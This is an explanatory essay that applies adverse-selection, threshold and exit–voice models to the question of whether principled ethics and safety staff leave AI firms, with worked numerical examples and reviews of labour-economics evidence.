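# Adverse selection among ethics and safety staff: do principled employees leave technology firms, and who remains?

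## Adverse selection and the claim about ethics and safety staff

Adverse selection occurs when the terms on offer drive away the better members of a group and keep the worse ones, usually because quality is hard to observe. Economists developed the idea to explain markets for used cars and insurance. People who worry about technology firms have since applied it to principled employees, meaning those who would give up pay or position rather than take part in work they think is wrong or dangerous. Principle in this sense is a matter of degree and is distinct from skill.

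The borrowed argument is that when a company does something its most scrupulous employees cannot accept, they decide they cannot change the company and quit. Their less scrupulous colleagues stay, so fewer people are left to object to what the company does next. Some who had been only moderately worried may then find the place harder to bear and quit as well. The resulting shift in the group's average views is informally called evaporative cooling.

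OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, is the usual example. Daniel Kokotajlo, who resigned from the company in April 2024, told Fortune (2024) that about 30 people there had been working on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AI with roughly the full range of human abilities) and that only about 16 remained. He described the departures as "people sort of individually giving up" rather than a coordinated walkout. The same reasoning applies to people who never join. A forum essay, *Devil's Advocate*, argued that if a field already has enough workers to keep going, urging conscientious people to avoid it will not stop the work and will leave the field with less conscientious people.

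The employees in question are mostly ethics and safety staff. Safety staff try to prevent serious harm from AI systems. Some do research; OpenAI's superalignment team, for example, studied ways to control systems far more capable than people. Others test models for dangerous abilities before release, write policy or build safeguards against misuse. Ethics staff work on fairness, social harm and the proper use of a firm's products, often in teams with "responsible AI" in their name. They might check whether a system makes more errors for one group of people than for another, or review a product before launch.

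Both groups usually advise rather than decide. A tester can report that a model is dangerous and recommend a delay, but the release decision normally belongs to executives who are also responsible for revenue and schedule. Firms treat their lawyers in much the same way, because somebody has to weigh the harm against everything else the firm wants, and specialists in harm assess only the harm. Even OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, created in May 2024, began as an advisory body to the board. An adviser whom nobody heeds can do little except object or leave.

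### The market for lemons

Akerlof (1970), in *The Market for "Lemons"*, set out the original argument with used cars, the bad ones being "lemons" in American slang. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2001), which awarded him a share of that year's economics prize, called the article "probably the single most important contribution" to the economics of information. In Akerlof's account, an owner learns over time how good her car is, but a buyer cannot tell, so good and bad cars sell at the same price. Owners of good cars keep them because that price, though more than a lemon is worth, is less than a good car is worth.

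Suppose the quality of a car, q, is spread evenly between 0 and 2. An owner values her car at q and a buyer would value it at 1.5q, so every car is worth more to a buyer than to its owner. If everyone could see q and buyers had enough money, all the cars would be sold.

When buyers can't see q, only owners whose cars are worth p or less to them will sell at a price p. For prices up to 2, the cars on offer then range in quality from 0 to p, with an average of p/2. A buyer who understands this values a car picked at random at 1.5 × p/2, or 0.75p, which is less than the price. Above a price of 2, every owner sells, but the average car is worth only 1.5 to a buyer. So no car sells at any price.

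These steps illustrate the collapse, although Akerlof's result concerns where the market ends up, not how it gets there. At a price of 2, every car is on offer, the average quality is 1, and buyers will pay 1.5. At 1.5, the owners of the best quarter of the cars withdraw, so the average drops to 0.75 and buyers will pay only 1.125. At 1.125, the best quarter of the remaining cars goes too, and buyers will pay about 0.84. Each round removes the best remaining cars, a sequence Akerlof described as "the bad driving out the not-so-bad", and so on up the scale.

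Whether the market collapses completely depends on the numbers, however. If buyers valued cars at more than twice what owners did, every car would stay on the market. Every owner would also sell if the worst car had a quality of 1 instead of 0, because at a price of 2 the average quality would be 1.5 and buyers would pay up to 2.25. Hidden quality always makes the price a poor deal for owners of the best cars, but it empties the market only when the spread in quality is wide compared with the gains from trade. The same condition applies when the model is used for employees.

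Akerlof's other main example, insurance, is closer to the case of staff. As premiums rise, healthy policyholders drop their cover, which leaves the insurer with a sicker and more expensive pool. Like employees who resign, these policyholders leave a group they already belong to, whereas the owner of a good car declines to enter the market.

### What labour economics predicts

Economists applied the model to jobs long before anyone applied it to AI companies, and the best-known version reaches the opposite conclusion, that the weaker workers, or "lemons", are the ones who leave. Greenwald (1986), in *Adverse Selection in the Labour Market*, started from the fact that an employer who has watched someone work knows more about that person's ability than a rival firm does. The employer concentrates on keeping its better workers, for instance by matching outside offers, and lets the others leave.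 People who change jobs are therefore weaker on average than people who stay. Other firms know this and pay job changers less, which gives good workers another reason to stay.

Gibbons and Katz (1991), in *Layoffs and Lemons*, looked for the effect in wage records. When a firm lays off part of its staff, it chooses whom to drop, so outsiders may infer that those workers were weak. They can't infer this when a plant closes, because everyone there loses their job. Gibbons and Katz compared 3,427 American men who had lost full-time jobs through layoffs or plant closings and had since found new ones. Among white-collar men with similar measured backgrounds, pay fell by 5.5 percentage points more after a layoff than after a closing. The laid-off men earned about 6% less in their new jobs, although the two groups had earned nearly the same in their old ones. There was no such gap among blue-collar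 men, which fits the theory, because seniority rules often decide which of them are laid off. Spells without work were also about 25% longer after layoffs.

That is suggestive, but the white-collar estimate is only about twice its standard error, and Gibbons and Katz called their results "not conclusive proof". Later work is mixed. Hu and Taber's *Displacement, Asymmetric Information, and Heterogeneous Human Capital* (2011) extended the American data to 2008 and found that the pattern clearly held only for white men, whose white-collar wages fell by about 6.5% after closings and 9.3% after layoffs. Black men and women in white-collar jobs lost more after closings. Kim's *Signaling Effects of Layoffs in South Korea* found earnings losses 11.5% greater for laid-off men than for men whose plants had closed.

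Employers decide layoffs, but the claim about principled staff concerns people who choose to leave. *A Test of Adverse Selection in the Market for Experienced Workers* (Lang and Weinstein, 2016) proposes a test that covers job changers in general. It compares two workers on the same pay, one of whom has just moved. If movers are weaker on average, the mover is probably less able than the stayer, and her new employer is for now paying her more than her work is worth. The stayer's employer is paying him less than his work is worth, because no rival knows how good he is. As employers learn more about both workers, pay should move towards ability, so the mover's wages should grow more slowly than the stayer's in the years after the move.

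Lang and Weinstein checked this against a survey that had followed Americans aged 14 to 22 in 1979 through three decades of work. After one year, they found either no difference or a gap of about 1% in the movers' favour. The movers were ahead by 1 to 2% after four years and by roughly 3 to 5% after ten. Almost every estimate that differed clearly from zero was in the opposite direction to the prediction. Lang and Weinstein concluded that adverse selection is not a major force behind job changes, and that people mostly move to jobs that suit them better or to the next step in a career. They acknowledged that the gains from such moves might mask some adverse selection, and that their test assumes real competition among hiring firms. They also offered another explanation for the layoff evidence. If a firm pays people of differing ability much the same, it will lay off the least able first,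 and those people will take the largest pay cuts even if outside employers can see exactly how able they are.

Evidence from the labor market closest to AI research gives Greenwald more support. *Reveal or Conceal?* (Wu, 2023) tracked people with doctorates in computer science. About a quarter of the papers by researchers in industry have a matching patent application, a sign of a more valuable result, and by default the application stays secret for 18 months. During that period, researchers with such papers changed employers less than those whose papers had no matching application. Once the applications became public, they moved more, and over three years those outside the biggest technology firms were 35% more likely to move to one. Employers apparently do keep researchers whose value only they can see. However, this result concerns researchers' skill and is not evidence about their conscience.

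Adverse selection in a labour market can also run in Akerlof's original direction. Herbst (2026), in *Asymmetric Information in Wage Contracts*, offered data-entry workers a choice between payment by output and an hourly wage that he set at random. When the hourly offer was 10% higher, the marginal worker who accepted it was more productive by 1.9% of the average. A lower hourly wage therefore loses the faster workers first, because they earn more when paid by output. The effect is modest, but it held after controlling for demographics and work experience. Herbst's workers knew their own speed and were offered a wage that did not depend on it, whereas Greenwald's employers can identify their good workers and bid for them.

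### From productivity to conscience

Greenwald's prediction assumes that employers want to keep their better workers, but they may not want to if "better" means more principled. A researcher who is willing to delay a launch costs the firm money in the short run, and a manager who sees her objections as an obstacle has little reason to match an outside offer.

Matching an outside offer might not be enough to keep an employee who objects to the firm's conduct. Suppose two researchers each earn $500,000 and could earn $400,000 elsewhere. One would need an extra $50,000 a year to tolerate the firm's conduct, and the other would need an extra $200,000. Economists call this extra pay a moral wage premium. The firm already pays $100,000 more than the alternative, which is enough to keep the first researcher, but the second will leave unless she gets a $100,000 raise. Some employees would not stay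 for any raise. Only a change in the firm's conduct would keep them, and that may cost far more than a salary.

Theory alone does not settle whether selection removes principled staff or retains them, because firms also have reasons to want them. Customers, regulators and recruits may trust a firm more if it has a serious safety team, and staff who catch real faults spare it expensive accidents. Principled people are often highly skilled, so firms that compete for skilled staff hire principled people too. Some principled staff also have strong reasons to stay. After Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, the leaders of OpenAI's superalignment team, resigned in 2024, Lawfare noted that the company was arguably the best place in the world for top researchers worried about AI risk, since it had the leading systems to study and immense resources.

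The parts of the analogy line up roughly as follows.

| Part of the model | Used cars | Principled staff |
|---|---|---|
| Seller | The owner | The employee |
| Quality | How good the car is | How much the employee would give up to avoid or stop harmful work |
| Price | One price for all cars that look alike | Pay, plus the firm's conduct and its readiness to listen |
| Buyer | A motorist who wants quality and cannot see it | An employer who can often see principle and may not want it |

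The analogy fits least well in the last row. Hidden information ruins the car market, but a principled employee leaves because of the firm's conduct, which she knows a good deal about. Her manager may also know who the objectors are. Gresham's law, the rule that bad money drives out good, suits this case better. Akerlof contrasted it with his car market because both parties to an exchange can presumably tell a good coin from a bad one. The good coins disappear because both kinds exchange at the same rate. A salary scale that pays scrupulous and unscrupulous employees the same has a similar effect, even when nothing is hidden.

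Regulators, journalists and job applicants can see that a company has a safety team, but not how its members would behave under pressure. So they rely on what they can see, such as resignations. In 2024, for example, a Lawfare article argued that new departures from OpenAI made it harder to dismiss the board's 2023 attempt to remove the chief executive, Sam Altman, as mere corporate politics.

Unlike cars, employees also influence one another, so those who remain may come to care less after a more principled colleague leaves. The firm can also hire a replacement, who may care more or less than the person who left.

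### Three separate claims

The argument about technology firms combines three claims that can be true or false independently: principled employees leave first, those who remain are less principled as a result, and the company then behaves worse because of it.

A count of resignations is weak evidence that principled employees are more likely to leave. Safety researchers also quit because they are tired, want to start a company or can earn more at a rival, as do their colleagues in product teams. Testing the claim requires comparing employees who left with those who could have left but stayed.

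We also cannot infer the character of the remaining staff from who left. When the most principled members of a fixed group leave, the average level of principle among the rest must be lower, but firms hire new people and employees change their minds. Some of the most worried may stay because they are worried and think they can do more from inside. In September 2026, Fortune (2026) reported a post by Marks, who said that he was writing in a personal capacity and not on behalf of Anthropic, OpenAI's main rival. He wrote that at the companies that develop AI, "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". Being concerned does not mean being ready to act, but his remark is hard to reconcile with the idea that everyone who cared has left.

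The claim about conduct is the hardest to test. Losing advisers may change very little if managers were already ignoring them, but it may change a great deal if a handful of them were the reason a dangerous model got tested at all. Cause and effect are also easy to confuse. Worsening conduct itself prompts principled people to resign, so a company that behaves worse after its safety staff leave might have done so even if they had all stayed.

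## A model of departures that cause further departures

Adverse selection gives a reason why the most principled employees might leave first, but the argument about technology firms also requires each departure to make the next more likely. In Akerlof's car market, the falling price does this. Employees on fixed salaries face no falling price, so something else must link one resignation to the next, most likely the loss of colleagues.

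A small model shows which assumptions produce unravelling (a chain of departures in which each round causes the next) and which prevent it. Its numbers are illustrative and do not describe any real firm.

Give each employee a level of principle, θ (the Greek letter theta), between 0 and 1, and suppose the staff are evenly distributed over that range, so that their average is 0.5. θ also serves as the employee's moral wage premium. If 1 stands for $200,000, someone with a θ of 0.25 must earn $50,000 more than she could elsewhere before she will stay. Let w be the pay advantage that the firm offers over other jobs, m the average principle of those who stay, and b the value an employee puts on having principled colleagues. Staying is then worth

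w + b·m − θ

and leaving is worth 0. An employee stays if her θ is no higher than w + b·m, which we can call the stay threshold.

### When one departure leads to the next

Suppose b is 1 and w is 0.3, a pay advantage of $60,000. Before anyone leaves, m is 0.5 and the threshold is 0.8, so the most principled fifth of the staff leave. The average θ among the rest is now 0.4, which lowers the threshold to 0.7, and another tenth of the original staff leave. The next threshold is 0.65. Each round of departures is half the size of the one before, and the threshold settles at 0.6. In total, 40% of the staff leave, half of whom would have stayed if the first group had. Those who remain have an average θ of 0.3.

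The resting point follows from a line of algebra. If everyone below a threshold t stays, their average is t/2, so the threshold stops moving when t = w + b·t/2, which gives t = w/(1 − b/2). With b at 1 and w at 0, the threshold halves each time, from 0.5 to 0.25 to 0.125, until the firm is empty. With w at 0.5 or more, the first threshold is already at least 1 and nobody leaves. The gap between a full firm and an empty one is thus a pay advantage of $100,000. (Akerlof's cars are the same model with w at 0 and b at 1.5, which is why his market empties too.)

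The formula also gives total departures, which equal the first round divided by 1 − b/2 as long as the chain stops before the firm is empty. The total is twice the first round if b is 1, but only about a ninth larger than the first round if b is 0.2. The value of b can't be worked out from a count of resignations.

There are decent reasons to think b is above zero. People who object to something at work want colleagues who will back them up, and some tasks fail unless more than one person cares about them. Besley and Ghatak (2016), in *Markets Incentives and the Evolution of Intrinsic Motivation*, modelled two-worker firms that produce something only if both workers make an effort. Some workers are motivated and others are selfish. A motivated worker whose colleague won't try produces nothing, so she has less reason to stay if she cares about the result. Safety work can be like this when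 one person finds a fault in a system but somebody else has to agree to delay the release.

However, the colleagues who influence an employee's decision to leave are probably the ones she works with. If the ten most principled members of a 30-person team leave, the team's average drops from 0.5 to 0.33. If ten equally principled people leave a company of 2,000, the company's average falls by less than 0.002. A chain of departures could plausibly spread through a safety team but not to the rest of the company.

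The departures could also stop because nobody is just below the threshold. In a staff of 100, suppose 80 people have a θ of 0.3 and 20 have a θ of 0.9, again with b at 1 and w at 0.3. The average θ is 0.42 and the first threshold is 0.72, so the 20 leave. The threshold then falls to 0.6, which is still twice the θ of the other 80, so nobody else leaves. The even distribution in the main example guarantees that each fall in the threshold leads someone else to leave, but the distribution in a real staff may have gaps.

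The rounds may not be visible. If employees could foresee the whole sequence, everyone above 0.6 would resign together. Kokotajlo's description of people at OpenAI giving up one by one fits the slower version better, but it fits equally well if b is zero and people took different lengths of time to decide.

### Staff who expect to change the firm

The model so far treats principle only as a reason to leave, but the person most troubled by a firm's work is often the one who would most value being able to improve it. Suppose the influence she expects to have is worth k·θ to her, where k measures her belief in reform. Staying is then worth w + b·m − θ + k·θ. If staff think the firm can't be reformed, k is near zero and the earlier results still hold.

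Even a weak belief that their work is useful can keep staff from leaving. With b at 1 and w at 0.3, as before, a k of 0.2 keeps the entire staff, since even the most principled employee just breaks even by staying. If the staff then lose that belief, and k drops to zero with pay unchanged, 40% of them leave. An outsider would see many resignations with no change in salaries and perhaps no dramatic change in conduct, only a decision that convinced people they were wasting their time.

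If k exceeds 1, the order of departure reverses and the least principled employees leave first, because each extra unit of principle now adds more to the value of staying than it takes away. If k is 1.5, b is 0 and w is −0.2, meaning that the firm pays $40,000 less than the alternatives, only employees with a θ above 0.4 stay, and the average rises from 0.5 to 0.7. One would expect a badly paid charity to work roughly this way. Valuing principled colleagues would not start a chain of departures here, because when the least principled leave, the average rises and the firm becomes more attractive to those who remain.

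Influence may also be worth little to moderately concerned staff and a great deal to very committed ones. If it is worth θ² instead of k·θ, with w at 0.2 and b at 0, staff with θ between about 0.28 and 0.72 leave and everyone else stays. The firm loses 45% of its staff and the average θ is still exactly 0.5, but only people with weak or very strong concerns remain.

| Pay advantage (w) | Value of principled colleagues (b) | Belief in reform (k) | Who stays | Share leaving | Average θ of those who stay |
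|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 0 | Everyone | 0% | 0.5 |
| 0.3 | 1 | 0 | Those below 0.6 | 40% | 0.3 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | Nobody | 100% | None |
| 0.3 | 1 | 0.2 | Everyone | 0% | 0.5 |
| −0.2 | 0 | 1.5 | Those above 0.4 | 40% | 0.7 |

In *Slackers and Zealots*, Gailmard and Patty (2007) model the reversed case much more fully for the civil service. Their "zealots" care about policy, their "slackers" care only about pay, and the government pays less than outside employers do. A legislature first decides how much discretion to give an official. The official then decides whether to make the effort to become an expert in her field, knowing that the expertise will be worth little in any other job. She can then stay or take the better-paid job, and the legislature decides how much discretion to give whoever holds the post in the next period.

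Slackers never become experts, and they always leave. A zealot who has become an expert stays if she values shaping policy herself, rather than leaving it to a successor, more than the pay she gives up by staying. The latitude to move policy towards her own views keeps her in the job. In Gailmard and Patty's words, "discretion is a substitute for money, but only for zealots". The legislature ends up with either short-stay clerks who know little or experts with an agenda. It can't have disinterested experts, because nothing it can offer would persuade a disinterested person to become one.

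So whether staff believe they can achieve reform depends partly on what the employer chooses to do. Job security matters for the same reason, since an official who may lose her post next year has less reason to invest in it. If the zealots' aims are too far from the legislature's, the legislature prefers to grant no discretion, and the zealots leave along with everyone else. A firm that keeps its safety staff purely advisory and can dismiss them at will is in much the same position as that legislature.

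The result depends on low pay, though. If the government outbid other employers, it would keep the slackers too. A leading AI company is probably closer to that situation, since a generous salary gives people a reason to stay whatever they think of the mission. Zealots also differ from principled employees, because a zealot wants policy to match her own preferences, which may be bad.

Gailmard and Patty also found an effect that works against unravelling. An expert zealot is less likely to stay when zealots are common, because she can take a better-paid job and trust that her successor will probably care as much about the work. She is more likely to stay when they are rare, because her successor may be indifferent to the policy. This corresponds loosely to a negative b in the threshold model. If b is −0.5 and a fifth of the staff are initially minded to go, only 16% end up leaving, because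 some of them find that they are needed. A safety researcher who says she can't leave now because nobody else would do the job is describing this effect, and I see no reason in theory why it should be weaker than the wish for like-minded company.

 

### What principled staff are worth to an employer

Employees in the threshold model can only stay or leave, but a disappointed employee may also stay and try less hard. In *Competition and Incentives with Motivated Agents* (2005), Besley and Ghatak modelled employers and workers who may each care about an organisation's mission, such as a school's method of teaching. Workers choose how hard to try, more effort makes a project more likely to succeed, and employers can pay a bonus for success. Workers who share their employer's mission try harder, even for a smaller bonus. When employers compete for staff, the only stable arrangement matches workers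 with employers who share their mission.

In the simplest case, where the employer values success more than the worker does and the worker's other options are poor, the best bonus is half the difference between their valuations. Say success is worth 0.6 to the employer and 0.2 to a worker who believes in the mission. The best bonus is then 0.2, the chance of success is 0.4 and the employer's expected profit is 0.16. If the employer abandons the mission and the worker stops caring, the best bonus rises to 0.3, the chance of success falls to 0.3 and expected profit falls to 0.09.

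This gives principled staff some influence over the firm even if they have no formal power. A change of direction might raise the value of success to the employer from 0.6 to 0.7 but leave the worker indifferent to success. If the worker believes in the present mission, the change would cut profit from 0.16 to about 0.12, so the employer doesn't make it. The employer does make the change if the worker never cared about the mission, because profit then rises from 0.09 to about 0.12. This is one way a less principled staff can make a company behave worse, and it doesn't depend on anyone voicing objections.

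Besley and Ghatak were thinking mainly of public services and charities, and they counted this resistance to change as a drawback. They also expected morale to fall after a change of mission, then recover as people who suited the new mission replaced those who didn't. If a firm works smoothly again a year after a wave of resignations, morale may therefore have recovered because the new staff believe in different things from the people who left.

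### Hiring

The threshold model has a fixed staff, but real firms recruit. If ten people with an average θ of 0.9 leave a staff of 100 whose average is 0.5, the average of the remaining 90 is 0.456. Filling the ten vacancies with people who average 0.5 raises the staff average only to 0.46.

Suppose the firm hires 107 people instead, which brings the staff to 197, almost double its original size. Recruits who average 0.5 raise the overall average to 0.480, while recruits who average 0.4 lower it to 0.425. A difference of 0.1 in the recruits' average thus moves the overall average by more than the loss of ten of the firm's most principled employees did. The recruits would need to average about 0.54 to bring the overall average back to 0.5.

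In a firm that doubles its workforce every year, hiring matters more than exits and soon matters more than what the founding staff believed. After three years, the original employees make up an eighth of the workforce even if none has left.

Growth can also raise the number of principled employees while their share falls. If θ was evenly distributed among the original 100 employees, 20 of them had a θ above 0.8. Ten of those leave, but about 21 of the 107 evenly distributed recruits are also above 0.8, so the firm ends the year with about 31. Whether the recruits make up for the loss depends on what the ten did, because a new recruit may care as much as the person who left but lack her seniority, knowledge of the systems and access to decision-makers.

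Recruits, however, are unlikely to be a random sample, because an applicant faces the same comparison as an employee. If she knows what the firm is like, she will join only if her θ is below the stay threshold. In the firm that settled at 0.6, such recruits would average 0.3, the same as the existing staff. Hiring raises the average only if applicants think better of the firm than its former employees do, or if the firm makes a special effort to attract people who would not otherwise join.

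### Attraction, attrition and evaporative cooling

Organisational psychologists described this loop in words long before anyone applied it to AI companies. In *The People Make the Place* (1987), Benjamin Schneider argued that people are drawn to organisations that suit them, organisations choose recruits who fit, and those who turn out not to fit leave. Over time, he argued, the staff grow more alike and their shared character becomes the organisation's. AURA Lab, a university research group, extends the cycle to online communities, where in the last stage members quietly stop logging in.

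Evidence for the first stage is thinner than the idea's popularity suggests. *Do People Make the Place?* tested it by giving people job offers from two organisations and asking them to accept one. The two groups were much alike, differing in their need for achievement but in none of the other psychological needs measured. That counts against strong sorting when people join, at least on those traits. It has no bearing on who leaves later or on whether people sort by conscience.

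The name "evaporative cooling" comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Evaporative Cooling of Group Beliefs* (2007). Physicists cool a cloud of atoms by holding it in a trap that only the fastest atoms can escape. Each atom that escapes takes more than its share of the energy, so the rest are colder on average. Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, suggested that something similar happens to groups of believers after a shock, when the doubters leave and the group becomes more fanatical even if no individual has changed his mind. His example was an email list where a few left-wing members kept insulting the libertarians. Most of the libertarians left, most of those who stayed stopped posting, and the list moved to the left.

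In a technology firm, the worried employees leave instead of the doubters, but the average shifts in the same way. The physics illustrates that shift but is a poor guide to unravelling, because it gives no reason for one departure to cause another. As the atoms cool, fewer of them are fast enough to escape, so the process slows down unless someone lowers the walls. Yudkowsky supplied a reason separately: once the moderates have gone, those who remain hear arguments from only one side and may become more extreme themselves. The threshold model leaves out this value drift because it holds each person's θ fixed. Yudkowsky advised groups to be slow to expel dissenters, since the next most moderate member then becomes the odd one out.

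Yudkowsky started from a study of a flying-saucer group. In 1954 Dorothy Martin, who lived near Chicago, predicted a catastrophic flood and told her followers that aliens would rescue them. Leon Festinger and two other psychologists joined the group under false pretences, and in *When Prophecy Fails* (1956) they reported that the believers became more fervent when neither the flood nor the aliens arrived. They attributed this to cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of holding a belief that the facts contradict. Yudkowsky proposed selection as another explanation, noting that one member had walked out as soon as the saucer failed to land.

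There now seems to have been little to explain. In *Debunking "When Prophecy Fails"*, Kelly (2025) found from Festinger's newly unsealed papers that the group had recruited energetically before the prophecy failed, and that afterwards its leader, Martin, recanted and the group dissolved. One of the psychologists, Henry Riecken, had let the members treat him as a spiritual authority. When he said his doubts were gone, Martin brightened and wrote the message explaining why the world had been spared. Kelly also cites studies of other groups, including Pentecostals, a Baha'i sect and the Jehovah's Witnesses, in which failed predictions generally weakened conviction or recruitment.

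If Kelly is right, no hardened core survived, so the case does not show departing moderates leaving one behind. No one established that the member who walked out was more sceptical than the rest, either. The arithmetic still holds for any group that loses people from one end of its range, but the process would lose its best-known example. Kelly's point about survivorship bias also applies to firms. Researchers find it easier to study groups that outlived a crisis than groups that fell apart, and a safety team that breaks up completely leaves no remaining members to interview.

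### Telling the cases apart

Two of the firms in the table lose 40% of their staff, but the remaining employees have an average θ of 0.3 at one and 0.7 at the other, so a head count cannot distinguish the firms. Distinguishing them would require measuring principle before anyone resigned, for example with a confidential survey asking employees what work they would refuse and how much pay they would give up to avoid it. Linking the answers to later departures would show whether the people leaving had high, low or middling θ. Asking employees only how worried they are would not be enough, since worry may go with a high θ, a high k or both.

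The value of b is harder to estimate because colleagues react to the same events. If a firm cuts its testing and five people resign over the next three months, each may have decided alone on the day of the announcement. A better test would examine principled employees who leave for reasons unconnected with the firm, such as a partner's job in another city. Their close colleagues should become more likely to quit than similar people in other teams if b is positive, and less likely if the sense of being needed has the stronger effect.

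For k, the survey would need to measure whether employees think they can change what the firm does, both before and after management overrules them on something important. Pay also matters, because staying at a firm when she could earn more elsewhere is some evidence that an employee believes in the work, while someone who stays for an extra $100,000 a year may or may not believe in it.

Finally, the survey would have to follow the same people over time and include recruits from their first week. The average could fall because more principled employees leave, because new recruits are less principled, or because long-serving employees gradually stop minding. Two anonymous surveys of the whole staff would not distinguish between these causes.

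## What is lost when critics leave, and what leaving can achieve

The threshold model describes who stays at a firm but not what they tell its managers. In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman argued that firms, voluntary organisations and states all perform badly at times, and that their managers can find out in two ways. Some customers or members leave, which he called exit. Others use voice, which he defined as any attempt "to change, rather than escape from, an objectionable state of affairs". Hirschman worried that exit weakens voice, because the people who leave first are often the ones who would have complained most effectively.

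Exit is useful because managers notice falling sales even if no customer complains. Hirschman thought this worked best when a firm had both alert and inert customers. Managers learn of the fault when the alert customers leave, and the inert customers' payments keep the firm running while it is fixed. If every customer were alert, the firm might go bankrupt before it could recover.

### The railway and the school

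Hirschman got the idea from Nigeria's state railway, which performed badly even though trucks competed with it for cargo as bulky as peanuts, which had to travel some 800 miles to port. The government covered the railway's losses, so its managers could tolerate losing customers, and the shippers who cared most about good service had already switched to trucks. Without the trucks, Hirschman thought, those shippers would have complained enough to get the service improved.

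He saw the same pattern in American public schools. When a school deteriorates, the parents who care most about education are the first to pay for a private one. The parents who remain care less, and school officials may welcome hearing fewer complaints.

The most demanding customers may leave first when quality falls, but not necessarily when prices rise. A shop that raises its prices loses the people who barely thought the goods worth buying. A fall in quality hurts some people much more than others. Suppose a free public school and a private school charging $5,000 a year are equally good until the public school declines. One family would pay $1,000 a year to undo the decline and another would pay $8,000. The second family leaves, even if it used to value the public school more than the first family did.

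The people who care most about quality leave first only if they have somewhere better to go. Hirschman noted that if the only alternatives are cheaper and worse, these people stay longest and have good reason to complain. A safety researcher who objects to a lapse at the company she considers the most careful in the industry is in this position, because she would consider any other AI company worse. If she worked for the company she ranks third, the same lapse might lead her to move to one of the two she ranks higher. So similar misconduct could lead staff to argue internally at one firm and resign at another.

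The railway and the school also stood to lose little money when people left. A private company does suffer when it loses a researcher it can't replace, so its managers have more reason to notice.

### Loyalty and the official who stays too long

Loyalty, in Hirschman's sense, is an attachment that makes a dissatisfied member stay longer than she otherwise would, which gives her objections time to work. He thought it most useful in organisations with close competitors, even though loyalty looks least rational there. Without some loyalty, the best critics would leave over a small decline that they could have reversed.

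The political theorist Brian Barry objected that loyal people may "suffer in silence". Gehlbach (2006), in *A Formal Model of Exit and Voice*, reconciles this objection with the view that loyalty encourages people to speak up by separating two kinds of loyalty. If loyalty makes leaving painful, leaders can treat loyal members worse, because those members will put up with more. If it makes objecting easier, because people feel a duty to speak up, the members may gain. An employee who would feel like a traitor at a rival firm has the first kind, which benefits her employer whether or not she speaks up.

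Hirschman also warned about officials who stay too long. An official who resigns over a war still lives in the country waging it, just as a researcher who leaves an AI company still lives with whatever the company builds. Since leaving doesn't let her escape the harm, she has a reason to stay and limit it. As the organisation gets worse, there is more harm to limit and she feels more needed, so she can always find a reason not to resign yet. In the threshold model, her belief in reform, k, would rise as the firm's conduct got worse, and would keep her there even if it were false.

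Hirschman had in mind officials in the Johnson administration who privately opposed the Vietnam War but did not resign in protest. He argued that their colleagues had tamed them by treating them as official dissenters. A doubter in that role could feel he had done his duty, while everyone else knew in advance what he would say and could discount it.

Hirschman himself was one of the young Jews who left Germany after Hitler came to power. Heins (2020) quotes a 1974 preface in which he traced the book to "a carefully repressed sense of guilt" about the weakened community they had left behind. He called the guilt intellectually absurd, because effective voice had been impossible whether one left or stayed.

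### Why the option of leaving gives criticism force

In Hirschman's account, people who can easily leave are less willing to object, but their objections carry more weight. He wrote that "the effectiveness of the voice mechanism is strengthened by the possibility of exit", because managers can safely ignore someone who has nowhere else to go.

Gehlbach's model shows how both can be true. Applied to a firm, it uses a number between 0 and 1 to represent how far the firm's conduct follows its staff's wishes. The staff want the number to be high and the managers want it to be low. If the staff leave, they get a payoff of s and the firm gets f. Because s and f add up to less than 1, both sides always prefer some compromise to a walkout.

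Managers offer staff who have not organised a deal worth s, just enough to keep them. Staff who organise bargain for an equal split of the gains from staying together and get (1 + s − f)/2, before the cost of organising. Organising therefore raises their share by (1 − s − f)/2, and they do it only if it costs less than that. The table uses illustrative numbers and a cost of 0.25.

| Staff's payoff from leaving (s) | Firm's payoff if they leave (f) | Share if unorganised | Share if organised | Do they organise? |
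|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.5 | Yes, and keep 0.25 after the cost |
| 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | No, and keep 0.4 |
| 0.4 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.7 | Yes, and keep 0.45 after the cost |

The staff in the second row have better jobs available elsewhere and don't protest, yet they end up better off than the staff in the first row, who do. Counting complaints would therefore give the wrong idea of who has influence. In the third row, losing staff would hurt the firm more, so organising becomes worthwhile again. Scarce researchers resemble the staff in the third row, since they have good offers elsewhere and their employer can't easily do without them.

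In Gehlbach's model, leaders know exactly what members want and all members are alike, so leaders always concede just enough to keep everyone. He acknowledges that leaders might allow some members to leave if members differed. Principled employees are the ones a firm is most likely to allow to leave, because it might have to change its conduct to keep them, which it would not have to do for anyone else.

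The model also implies that leaders always have a reason to make organising harder, but only sometimes have a reason to make leaving harder. Gehlbach points to dictators who let dissidents emigrate while cracking down on protest at home. A firm that gives its critics generous severance pay may have similar reasons.

### Whether people with alternatives speak up less

The most direct evidence on employees comes from three studies of dissatisfaction at work, which the psychologist Caryl Rusbult and her colleagues published in 1988. They tested whether job satisfaction, how much a person had invested in the job and the quality of their alternatives predicted four responses: leaving, speaking up, waiting patiently for improvement and neglecting the work. Better alternatives encouraged people to leave or speak up and discouraged waiting, but had no link with neglect. Satisfaction and investment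 also encouraged speaking up, and investment did so most strongly among people who were otherwise satisfied. On these findings, a long-serving employee who mostly likes her job and has an offer from elsewhere would probably speak up.

An experiment on British patients found no trade-off either. In *Testing Hirschman's exit, voice, and loyalty model* (2021), participants read about a decline in the service at their family doctor's practice and were told they had zero, one or four other practices to choose from. The number of alternatives had no effect on whether they would complain. Participants were more satisfied and less inclined to leave when the practice acknowledged the problem and promised to improve. The scenario was hypothetical, and patients risk much less by complaining than employees do.

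Evidence from airline passengers gave Hirschman's simpler claim more support, though perhaps for a different reason. In *Exit, Tweets and Loyalty*, Gans, Goldfarb and Lederman (2017) collected several million tweets that mentioned or addressed the seven major American airlines between August 2012 and July 2014. They matched many of the tweets to the sender's home city and compared them with daily records of late flights. They tracked the same airline in the same market from day to day to separate the effect of delays from lasting differences between markets. Passengers tweeted more on days when flights were late, and the increase was larger where the airline dominated the local airport.

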